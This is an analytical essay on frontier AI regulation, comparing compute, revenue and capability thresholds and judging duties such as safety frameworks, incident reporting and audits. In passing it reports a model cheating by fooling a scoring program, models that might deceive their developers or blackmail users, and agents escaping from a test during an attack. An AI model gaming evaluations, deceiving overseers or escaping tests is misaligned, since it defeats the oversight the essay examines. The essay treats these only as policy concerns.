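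The FRONTIER Act explicitly counts this later training. The table assumes that the state laws also count it and that the developer sells the model in Europe.

| Law or proposal | After the first training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | The same |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not covered | A frontier model, but the developer's revenue is too low for the strictest duties |
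| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Covered, with the duties of a "large" developer |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered |

In Europe the developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, unless it rebutted the presumption. It could estimate its training compute in advance, so it would have time to prepare.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor. Whether a developer qualifies would depend on its finances on the first day of each month, and a newly qualifying developer would have 90 days to publish. If the bill had been law for more than a year and a developer first qualified on June 1, its framework would be due on August 30. The developer could release a model on July 15, and the public might not see the framework until more than six weeks later. Only "very large" developers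 would need a review by a licensed verification organization.

Anthropic's framework would also require a report, called a system card, whenever a developer released a model materially more capable in one of four risk areas than any it had released before. This trigger depends on capability, but only relative to the developer's own earlier models. According to Cravath, Trump's voluntary scheme of June 2026 would add only a request for government access up to 30 days before a broader release.

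Suppose the developer's revenue doubles to $600 million. The strictest state duties begin to apply, although the model's capabilities haven't changed. Suppose also that a rival uses only 5 × 10^24 FLOP to distill the model into a smaller one that is equally good at hacking. None of the compute triggers covers the smaller model, though the European Commission could still designate it.

The FRONTIER Act would cover developers based on computing power, revenue and spending, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, wrote that it would set obligations according to what a system can do. Capability matters only after a developer is covered, because a large developer's framework must describe the risk thresholds it uses to judge whether each model could cause a catastrophe. Companies would largely set these thresholds themselves, subject to minimum requirements that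 the Commerce Department would write.

The bill was still in committee in September, when Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

### Capability levels in safety frameworks

Leading developers' safety frameworks mostly describe dangerous abilities in words. They don't base a model's required safeguards on revenue, or on training compute alone.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical if it could create new ones. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development, so discovering a Critical capability just before release is too late.

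Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold, CB-2, for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2. A model can thus be dangerous without reaching a given threshold, and whether it has reached one depends partly on how experts interpret words such as "novel".

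Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Its early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels, which gives engineers time to prepare and allows for some error in the tests.

If, after reinforcement learning, the hypothetical model could break into well-defended networks without human help, OpenAI's framework would probably rate it High. If the model could help experts reproduce a known pathogen but not design a new one, it would not reach CB-2. Google's approach might have raised an alert after the first training. Doubling the developer's revenue would not change any of these results. The distilled copy would reach the same cyber level as the original.

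These frameworks come closer than the laws to making duties rise with capability. They also depend much more on measurement, because a company can add up its training compute but has to interpret the results of a capability test.

### How well tests measure capability

In June 2026, METR published three very different estimates of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

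METR put the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. If a law imposed extra duties on models with time horizons above 40 hours, whether those duties applied to this model would depend entirely on the scoring method. METR said the figures were not robust, and it had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

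How a test should score cheating depends on what the test is for. An employer who wants working software should count a cheated task as a failure. A safety regulator may also care about the cheating itself, because a model that finds a hidden way to fool a scoring program has shown skill at getting around a barrier. Counting the attempt only as a failure would lower the model's score and might put the model outside the law's scope despite this worrying behavior.

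A model's test score also depends on the setup around it. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard setup and 99.9 percent with a setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. ARC Prize published both results on the same day, so the difference wasn't due to progress over time.

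ARC Prize treats the standard setup as the fair way to compare companies. A regulator assessing danger might prefer the higher score, because criminals would use whatever setup worked best. Neither score shows whether Astra could hurt anyone, because the test consists of puzzle games. But a hacking test would involve the same choice of setup, and a law that set its threshold at 80 percent would also have to specify which setup to use.

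Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls this surrounding software "agentic scaffolding". It might give the model memory, tools and the ability to retry a failed step. Ansari argues that an agent's capability may lie as much in the scaffolding as in the model, which is awkward for laws that regulate models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that the AI Act's duties refer to "models" while the risk was shifting toward systems and agents.

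### "Cannot rule out"

Tests can show that a model has an ability more conclusively than they can show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a protected network can clearly do so, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have had poor tools or too little time. A developer that wants to show that its model can't do something therefore has to consider setups that its staff never tried.

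Developers often assign a model to a risk level as a precaution. OpenAI did this in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. On August 7 it said it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach Critical, and on September 1 it named Astra its first Critical model in that area. The August statement let the company strengthen its controls on internal work before it settled the classification.

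Requiring safeguards can be reasonable even when a model probably doesn't have a dangerous ability. Suppose extra safeguards cost $20 million, and leaving them out would lead to an expected loss of $2 billion if the model had the ability. The safeguards are worth their cost if there is more than a 1 percent chance that it does. A test that lowers the estimated chance from 30 percent to 5 percent is informative, but doesn't justify leaving out the safeguards.

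The "cannot rule out" wording makes the trigger depend on what people know as well as on what the model can do. It puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives it a reason to test thoroughly, because good evidence of safety lets it avoid the safeguards. If the rule applied only after someone proved the danger, the developer would have a reason not to test for it.

But if the available tests are poor, a developer may be unable to rule out any dangerous ability, and could have to apply safeguards meant for a few dangerous models to many harmless ones. A law using this standard would need to state how much doubt is enough to require safeguards. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was similarly cautious in one of its definitions, which covered models that showed dangerous abilities or "could be easily modified" to show them, even if the developer had added safeguards.

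### Computing power after training

Another weakness of training-compute thresholds is that people can make a finished model more capable by using more computing power when they run it. For example, they can let it reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer.

Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

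1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

An attacker can run a model many times on the same task without training it further, so its training compute doesn't change. Repetition works well for hacking, because the attacker can easily tell which attempt succeeded, but less well for making a pathogen, because checking each answer might take weeks in a laboratory.

Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more computing power when it answers. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If they are right, the second model would fall far below even the EU threshold. Ansari adds that none of the three compute-threshold regimes he reviewed, in the EU, the United States and Britain, attaches a duty to computing power used after training.

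Some newer methods still add to training compute. Reasoning models usually learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which the FRONTIER Act counts. It also counts fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large training program into stages. Caputo thought regulators might have to read the AI Act's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" broadly to cover reasoning models. But no method of counting training compute can include the 100 attempts in the hacking example.

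Caputo also reported in early 2025 that pretraining might be reaching its limits. But Anthropic delayed pretraining in November 2026, so that stage evidently still mattered. A large training run is therefore still a useful warning that a model may be powerful, though a small run is weaker evidence that a model isn't powerful.

A law could regulate the use of computing power directly, for example by requiring cloud companies to identify customers who run very large jobs. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting how people run models and found that companies already use the technology behind 15 of them. None was adequate against a technically advanced government that wanted to cheat. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude more on users' privacy than monitoring a training run.

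The alternative is to keep training compute as a filter but set the threshold low, and at first require only a cheap screening test for models above it. Suppose a low threshold covers 300 models, screening costs $50,000 per model, and full compliance costs $20 million per model. Imposing every duty on all 300 would cost $6 billion. Screening them would cost $15 million, and if 10 needed the full set of duties, compliance for those 10 would add $200 million. The saving depends on a screening test that rarely misses a dangerous model, and developers and regulators don't have one yet.

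## Whether duties should rise with capability

Even a perfect screening test would show only what a model can do, not whether the developers of more capable models should have more duties.

The principle is that if two developers differ only in how far their AI systems could enable a severe harm, the one with the more capable systems should have at least as many duties to prevent that harm, and above some level of capability it should have more.

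Capability here means the ability to enable a particular harm. A developer whose model progresses from school algebra to research mathematics takes on no new duties unless the mathematics helps someone carry out an attack. The wording "at least as many" allows a wide range of weak models, such as a student's model and a slightly better one, to trigger no duties at all. The principle also leaves open how to treat developers who differ in other ways, such as their customers or safeguards.

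A bolder version would let capability alone determine a developer's duties. That would be simpler to apply, but few people defend it when they think about particular cases. Bommasani and colleagues call regulation proportionate when a company's obligations match the risk and the company has the resources to comply. Their standard is based on risk, which can differ greatly from capability.

### Equal capability, unequal risk

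Suppose three companies have identical copies of a model that is good at breaking into hospital networks. The first lets 40 vetted security researchers use it on computers with no internet connection. The second sells online access to a million people, with a filter that stops 95 percent of attempts at misuse. The third publishes the model's files, and a million people download them and can switch off any filter.

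Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to attack a hospital, an attacker who gets past the safeguards succeeds 20 percent of the time, and each success causes $50 million of damage.

| How people get the model | Would-be attackers a year | Share who get past the safeguards | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 vetted researchers | 0.0004 | 100% | $4,000 |
| A million online customers | 10 | 5% | $5 million |
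| A million downloads | 10 | 100% | $100 million |

The expected damage is 25,000 times as high in the last row as in the first, although the model is the same. It would be silly to make the first company build the same misuse filter as the second. Hospitals could also change all three figures by improving their own defenses.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) similarly argues that developers' safety frameworks and the compute thresholds in laws specify what a developer must do as capability rises, but include little about who may obtain the capability. The paper proposes using the same thresholds and tests to sort users into tiers of access.

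Capability can also be hard to assign to a single model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a developer that has removed dangerous knowledge of biology from a very capable agent but also has a much weaker model that retains it. Testing either model may reveal nothing alarming, but the agent could consult the weaker model. A sensible rule would therefore take into account what a developer's systems can do together.

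A supporter of the principle can accept all this and still argue that access and safeguards are easier to change than capability. If a thief copied the first company's files and published them, the expected damage would rise from $4,000 to $100 million, so the company has a strong reason to guard its files even though its current risk is tiny. Capability is therefore a good basis for the duty to prevent theft, but duties such as filtering requests and checking customers should also depend on who has access.

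The FRONTIER Act, the frontier-model bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, includes a risk-based standard that treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $10 billion of benefits and $1 billion of expected catastrophic losses would pass, while a model with $500 million of benefits and $600 million of losses would fail. This is a poor way to decide how many safeguards a model needs, though it may be the right way to decide whether the model should exist. The standard wouldn't require a $5 million safeguard for the first model, even if that safeguard would remove most of the $1 billion risk.

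### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. A threshold that moves with the best models avoids this. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes one that a regulator could reset every three months to cover any new model at least a tenth as large as the largest model so far. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that linking thresholds to the largest training runs may keep the number of regulated models manageable.

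A threshold that rises with the training compute of the largest model can exempt a model that is still dangerous, if it applies to models already in use. If the largest model today took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a threshold set at one tenth of that, 5 × 10^25, would cover a model trained with 10^26. If the largest model a year later took five times as much, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 and would no longer cover the 10^26 model, even though that model had not changed.

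Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, make the problem worse. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Suppose a closed model became able in January to guide a novice through making a pathogen. If downloadable models lag closed ones by four months, people could download a model with that ability in May. A law that covered only models within three months of the best would never apply to the downloadable model. A law with a six-month window would cover it for about two months and then stop, though copies would still be on thousands of computers.

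The four-month figure is an average for general ability, and open models may be further behind in biology. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months, and a six-month window would miss the open model altogether. (The post also warns that some companies that run open models for others may run them badly, which would make the gap look bigger than it is.)

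The gap may also shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a model in which extra computing power brings diminishing improvements, so the largest AI models gradually lose their advantage over cheap ones. In that case, a threshold just behind the frontier would separate AI models that hardly differ. This result is only theoretical, and the paper stresses how quickly the field is changing.

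People who favor moving thresholds can reasonably reply that regulators have few experts, who should study the newest models. They can also argue that once everyone can download a dangerous model, restricting an older closed one with the same ability protects nobody.

The existence of a free substitute is a good reason to lift the restriction on an old model, but the model's age alone is not. Without a free substitute, an old model is as dangerous as it ever was. The FRONTIER Act handles part of this sensibly, because its exception for publicly accessible information excludes what people can get only from another general-purpose AI model. Otherwise two developers could release equally dangerous models and each use the other's as an excuse.

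The same law can use a moving threshold for the duty to let outsiders test new models and a fixed threshold for the duty to restrict access to a dangerous ability.

### Why some duties must come first

A law can't require tests only of models that tests have shown to be dangerous. Someone has to run the test first, so at least one duty must depend on something other than the test's result.

The circularity affects what developers would choose to know. Suppose a test costs $1 million, has a 10 percent chance of finding a dangerous ability, and triggers duties costing another $20 million if it does. Testing then costs the developer $3 million on average. If the law applied only to models known to be dangerous, a developer could save that money by not testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive particularly harmful because the public currently relies on large developers for most of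 what it knows about the risks.

A legislature could reverse the incentive by treating an untested model as dangerous. A developer would then pay $20 million for not testing, compared with the $3 million that testing would still cost. This only works if the developer can't choose an easy test, so an outsider would have to set the test or at least check it.

Timing is a further problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to appear mostly during training, when they are also hardest to measure. A model might become able to deceive its developer halfway through a training run, weeks before anyone fully evaluates it.

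Developers have to keep training records, guard the files and run a screening test before any duties can scale with capability. The law has to base these early duties on something a developer knows in advance, such as its planned training compute, its research budget or the kind of data it plans to use. Bommasani and colleagues describe useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what people can measure. A crude threshold is acceptable for the early duties, provided they are cheap to meet.

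### Whether the law can keep up

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate about a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose safety bill the White House had opposed.

To illustrate his remark, if the length of task that AI systems can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in three years. A system that could do a one-hour task at the start could do a 512-hour task at the end, which is about 13 weeks of full-time work. The result depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. The increase would be about 35-fold if the doubling took seven months, and only eightfold if it took a year. Danger also does not rise in direct proportion to task length.

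The freeze came from a June 2026 draft bill, a predecessor of the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that states could still have regulated how people use AI, but no longer how developers build it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that states couldn't address new harms "in an era of fast-moving technology", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

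Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, responded to Fiefia's side by arguing that companies need one consistent national standard. He mentioned online safety laws that require companies to check a user's age while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also said differing rules are especially expensive for small businesses. His examples are real problems, and they support having a single standard, but they don't support keeping it unchanged for three years.

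One of the better arguments for tying duties to capability is that the law can respond quickly. If a national law required stronger safeguards for any model that could break into a power company's network, that requirement would apply as soon as a model could do so, without another vote. A freeze on state laws would then matter less, but it would still matter for harms nobody had anticipated, so a state or a federal agency needs the power to extend the law to cover them.

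The rest of the law has to keep up as well. The FRONTIER Act would allow two years between reviews of its thresholds, enough time for six doublings (a 64-fold increase) at the same assumed pace. Officials would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year. The bill would also require them to revoke an outside verification organization's license if new technology made its methods obsolete, which is a good way to update a test without rewriting the law.

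Fast change is also a reason to avoid very detailed rules, which can soon become red tape. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, recommends requiring frontier developers to meet certain principles while mostly leaving them to decide how.

### When duties should fall

Models tend to gain abilities, so a principle that only adds duties would give developers more obligations with each new model and never remove any. People who worry about burdensome regulation are right to ask what evidence would justify reducing those obligations.

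A duty that was once justified can become excessive when a company improves its other safeguards. Suppose a company with a million online customers faces expected damage of $5 million a year from misuse, and checking every customer's identity would remove 80 percent of it. The checks would cost $3 million a year and prevent $4 million of damage, so they would be worth requiring. If the company then improved its filter so that only 0.5 percent of misuse attempts got through, the expected damage would fall to $500,000. The same checks would then prevent only $400,000 of damage, and a law that still required them would impose an excessive burden.

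The company would have to keep the filter, of course, since a quiet year isn't evidence against the safeguard that made it quiet.

Duties should also fall if a better test finds that a model lacks an ability its developer couldn't previously rule out, or if the likely victims improve their defenses. Once power companies fix the flaws that a model can exploit, its skill at exploiting them no longer justifies much regulation. Letting a developer publish a model's files should still require stronger evidence than letting it stop filing monthly reports, because nobody can undo publication.

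Legislatures can force a review with a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless they renew it. In the June draft, the federal duties to publish safety information and undergo audits would have expired after three years. But Congress can fail to renew a rule because it is busy or divided, and the rule then expires even if it works.

The FRONTIER Act's harshest measure is better designed. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order.

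Short deadlines make sense for an order that can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, but much less sense for incident reporting, which is cheap and provides the evidence for deciding what else to drop. A scheduled review would suit reporting better, with the duty continuing unless officials decide to end it.

### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of the trouble with thresholds by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample legal text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. They don't commit to particular duties, which could range from disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants.

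A company knows its research budget before it trains anything, so a threshold based on that budget isn't circular. Research budgets also change more slowly than the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little training compute to fall under California's SB 1047. A rule for large developers would have covered it because OpenAI made it.

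Regulators would also avoid some tedious disputes about what counts as training. These include whether to count the computing power wasted when a run fails halfway and engineers restart it from a saved copy, and whether to count the computing power used to generate artificial training data. States could answer differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in its neighbor.

Their best argument is that some dangers don't come from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a reckless release. They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after selling it, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. An AI system that millions of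 people use every day needs continuous attention, as a bank does.

A company might try to escape these duties by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to deal with this in banking and labor law, and that the trick would be obvious with so few frontier developers. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous models from smaller companies become common.

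Their proposal competes less with capability-scaled duties than it seems to. A spending threshold determines which companies the law covers, but it can't determine whether a company should restrict one of its models. In their account, a covered developer might also have to disclose decisions likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. They accept that extra requirements might be reasonable for a developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability, though they would write such a rule cautiously while experts disagree about which abilities are highly dangerous.

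### Regulating uses and outcomes

Other people would regulate how AI is used and leave developers alone. A bank regulator understands lending, and an applicant who is unfairly refused a loan suffers equally whether the model behind the decision is large or small. This approach also leaves developers free to experiment, and nobody has to measure a model's general abilities. A legislature could go further and regulate only outcomes, by making companies pay for the harm they cause and letting them work out how to avoid it.

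Making developers pay for harm after it happens works well for ordinary accidents but badly for disasters whose damage exceeds the company's assets. If a developer with $2 billion in assets causes $100 billion of damage, it can pay for at most 2 percent, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer would want to know what the model can do and would probably demand tests.

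Rules about uses have a different weakness. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model may learn to deceive people during training, and that its users usually can't detect this. The user may even be the victim, for instance if an AI system blackmails them.

They also argue that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules for developers, because many more people have to follow them. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other opportunities. On their reading, an employer might have needed both documents to post a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees it. The employer in their example is a small business, and they say the bill exempted small enough businesses that used AI, but a larger employer would have had the same absurd problem.

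That is an argument against a badly drafted definition. A bill could cover only software that rejects applicants or ranks them for rejection, and exclude job advertisements. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves think impact assessments might be reasonable for a bank or insurer that lets AI decide on loans or claims.

### Three cases

Each approach looks good on the example that its supporters had in mind. Three awkward cases are a better test.

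| Case | Duties that rise with capability | Duties for large developers | Rules for uses and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A powerful model used only inside its developer | Covered, if duties start before release | Covered | Mostly missed until something goes wrong |
| A small firm's dangerous specialized model | Covered, if someone tests it | Missed | Misuse is punishable, perhaps too late |
| A weak model that decides on hiring | Missed | Missed | Covered |

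A powerful model can be dangerous before its developer releases it. The July attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test that involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of powerful systems. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so it might not apply to another attack like the one on Hugging Face. It also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the prior year, so it would not cover a new system in its first months on sale, however dangerous the system was.

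A rule for large developers handles this case best, because it doesn't depend on what the company has released. A capability rule also works if its duties begin during training or at first internal use. According to research that Ansari cites, the EU's AI Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, though how the duties would work in practice has not been worked out. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use and would allow emergency orders to stop that use. A legislature could also write a rule for one internal use, such as trading on financial markets, but it would have to anticipate each use.

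A company with 12 employees could spend $5 million training a model on virus data to design vaccines, and the model could turn out to be equally good at making viruses spread faster. The company's budget is 0.5 percent of Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold, so a rule for large developers would not cover it.

The capability principle covers the company, but current laws based on compute mostly wouldn't. The FRONTIER Act would exclude it both because its model is small and because the bill covers only models trained on broad data and designed for a wide range of tasks. Training data would be a better trigger. A law could require a screening test for any model trained on detailed information about dangerous viruses, whatever the size of the model or the company.

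A safeguard isn't excessive merely because the company that needs it is poor. Bommasani and colleagues want obligations that organizations have the resources to meet, and $20 million of safeguards would bankrupt this company. But the government could pay for the test, and the company could keep the model on secure computers and let only a few vetted scientists use it. As with the hospital model, restricting access this way removes most of the risk fairly cheaply. If the company can't afford even that, it probably shouldn't build the model.

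A rule about uses helps here too. Companies that make DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would stop some attackers whichever model they used.

A retailer uses a weak model, simple enough to train on a laptop, to reject job applicants. The model, trained on the retailer's past decisions, turns away 300 qualified people a year because of where they live. No dangerous-capability test would flag it, and its developer might have three employees.

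Capability is the wrong measure here, and the retailer's duties should depend instead on how many people the program affects and how much they stand to lose. The power to reject applicants should not count as a capability, since the program has that power only because the retailer gave it the job. If capability included any authority that people delegate, a coin toss would be highly capable whenever someone used it to make an important decision.

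Maldonado similarly concludes that discrimination should be left to laws about use, which would be separate from frontier rules but cross-referenced with them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* also treats frontier regulation as an addition to rules about uses. Caputo found that governments often combine the two in practice.

### The version that survives

The principle that capability alone should set a developer's duties fails in the hospital and hiring examples. A narrower version works better: for a specified severe harm, a developer's duties to control its systems should rise with the systems' ability to enable that harm, to the extent that access, safeguards and outside defenses leave a risk that more duties would reduce.

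This version has to be combined with the other two approaches. The trigger for the first tests and for protecting files has to be something a developer knows in advance. Research budget would work for most frontier developers, while the kind of training data would be a better trigger for small specialized firms. Use-based rules would cover the retailer and anyone else who lets a simple program make an important decision.

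Tying duties to capability is also hard in practice because capability tests are poor. A legislature that relied on them for every expensive safeguard would get many cases wrong. Until the tests improve, it may have to put large developers under some duties that their models don't need, and accept that a few dangerous models from small companies won't be covered. That is a reason to keep the early duties cheap and to specify in each expensive one what evidence would end it.

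## Which duties in frontier AI laws pass the tests

A frontier AI law can contain both useful and wasteful duties, so anyone assessing whether it is burdensome should judge each duty separately. That means asking what harm the duty addresses, what evidence suggests it works, whether a cheaper rule would work as well, and whether another duty already does the same job.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 draw mostly on the same short list of duties, as do the two main federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for frontier models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included two more duties that later laws mostly left out.

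### Publishing a safety framework

All of these texts call for large developers to write a safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, the framework must explain how the developer decides whether a capability is dangerous and whether to release a model or use it internally, how it protects the model's files, and how it responds to incidents. The developer must publish the framework and follow it. Companies that sign the European code send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and may publish a summary instead of the full text.

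The duty addresses the danger that a developer never decides in advance what would be too risky, or quietly relaxes its standards when a rival gets ahead. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, outsiders could compare the old policy with the new one because the company had published both. Publication didn't prevent the change, but the case is evidence that it makes backsliding visible. The FRONTIER Act would add some pressure by requiring a developer to publish, within 30 days, its reasons for any significant change.

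The leading developers already publish frameworks, so the extra cost is small. Sending the frameworks only to officials would save little, since most of the work is writing them and the bill lets companies black out trade secrets.

But a developer that must follow its own framework has a reason to promise very little. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could pay up to $1 million for each day of a violation, and a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is too vague to violate. The bill deals with this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements. A law that only lists the topics a framework must cover could let companies write frameworks that commit them to nothing.

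The bill also requires a shorter report on each new model. The report must include the results of any catastrophic risk assessment, which is useful, and a list of the languages the model supports, which has no obvious connection to preventing a catastrophe. Large developers would also have to register, and privately held ones would have to name everyone who owned at least 5 percent of the company in the past five years. The names of current owners might reveal foreign control, but officials would have less obvious use for the names of former owners. Congress could drop the requirements to list languages and former owners without weakening the rest of the bill, though this would save companies very little money.

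### Reporting incidents

If a developer's model attacks one company, a quick report could help others defend themselves. The July attack on Hugging Face also hit four other services. The deadlines for such reports differ.

| Law or proposal | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State emergency officials, or another authority if someone is in danger |
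| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | State officials |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The Commerce Department, or the police if someone is in danger |

A short deadline for reporting an incident need not be very burdensome. The FRONTIER Act requires the report to give the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, whether it involved internal use, and anything else the department adds by regulation. The developer can correct the report later.

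The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack injured nobody, so a developer probably wouldn't have to report a similar one as a loss of control, though the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control but doesn't define the phrase, so a company could argue that agents that escaped from a test were still under control because its engineers could switch them off.

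Europe has already had this problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. The company also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may partly explain this. It recommends reading the law more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily.

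These cases show that a reporting duty can fail, but there is little direct evidence on whether reports are useful when officials do get them. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review every report and send Congress an anonymized summary each year from 2028, but not to warn other companies. If officials only kept the reports on file, the duty would do little to stop an attack from spreading. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that requires the department to issue warnings.

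### Protecting whistleblowers

An employee might report an incident that their company hides. SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for such warnings. Anthropic's draft also protects whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts, and Utah's failed HB 286 would have given them a right to sue.

The best evidence for legally protecting employees who speak up comes from Boeing, where employees who knew about the alarming simulator test apparently didn't tell the FAA. Legal protection might have led them to report it, though we can't be sure.

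The duty to protect whistleblowers costs a company almost nothing until someone reports a concern. Relying on general employment law would be cheaper, but it often protects only people who report that their employer broke the law, and a reckless decision about an AI model may be legal.

The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections. The broader draft it came from included them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors later split that draft into separate bills, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean they changed their minds. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone, including an employee, report an incident confidentially. But nothing in the bill would stop an employer from firing an employee if it learned she had made a report.

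*Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, sensibly lists reporting rules and whistleblower protections among the steps governments can take without creating significant barriers to innovation. It also argues that if transformative AI may arrive fairly soon, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth its cost. This goes too far, because it would justify a $50 million audit even when a $5 million one would find the same problems.

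### Outside audits

An auditor can check whether a developer follows its safety framework or whether the framework is any good, and a developer can pass the first check with a weak framework.

Illinois's SB 315 requires the first kind of check. The FRONTIER Act would require it every year for large developers. The Act would also require very large developers to have a licensed verification organization judge, at least every six months, whether their framework and safeguards are adequate.

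In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. This is good evidence that outsiders with enough access can find things a company missed. It is weaker evidence for a yearly compliance audit, which could consist mostly of reading records.

At a debate in December 2026, Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA said that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, Keith reported. He suggested borrowing from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Defining this is easy for a compliance audit, because the auditor can measure the company against its own framework, but not yet for a review of adequacy. The FRONTIER Act would have the reviewer judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can reliably measure either.

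Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind HB 286, raised the problem of companies choosing and paying their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act forbids the compliance auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payments that depend on the audit's results. It also protects licensed reviewers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. That might persuade more firms to enter a new and risky business, but it removes one reason for them to be careful, so the main deterrent to careless reviews would have to be the threat of losing their license.

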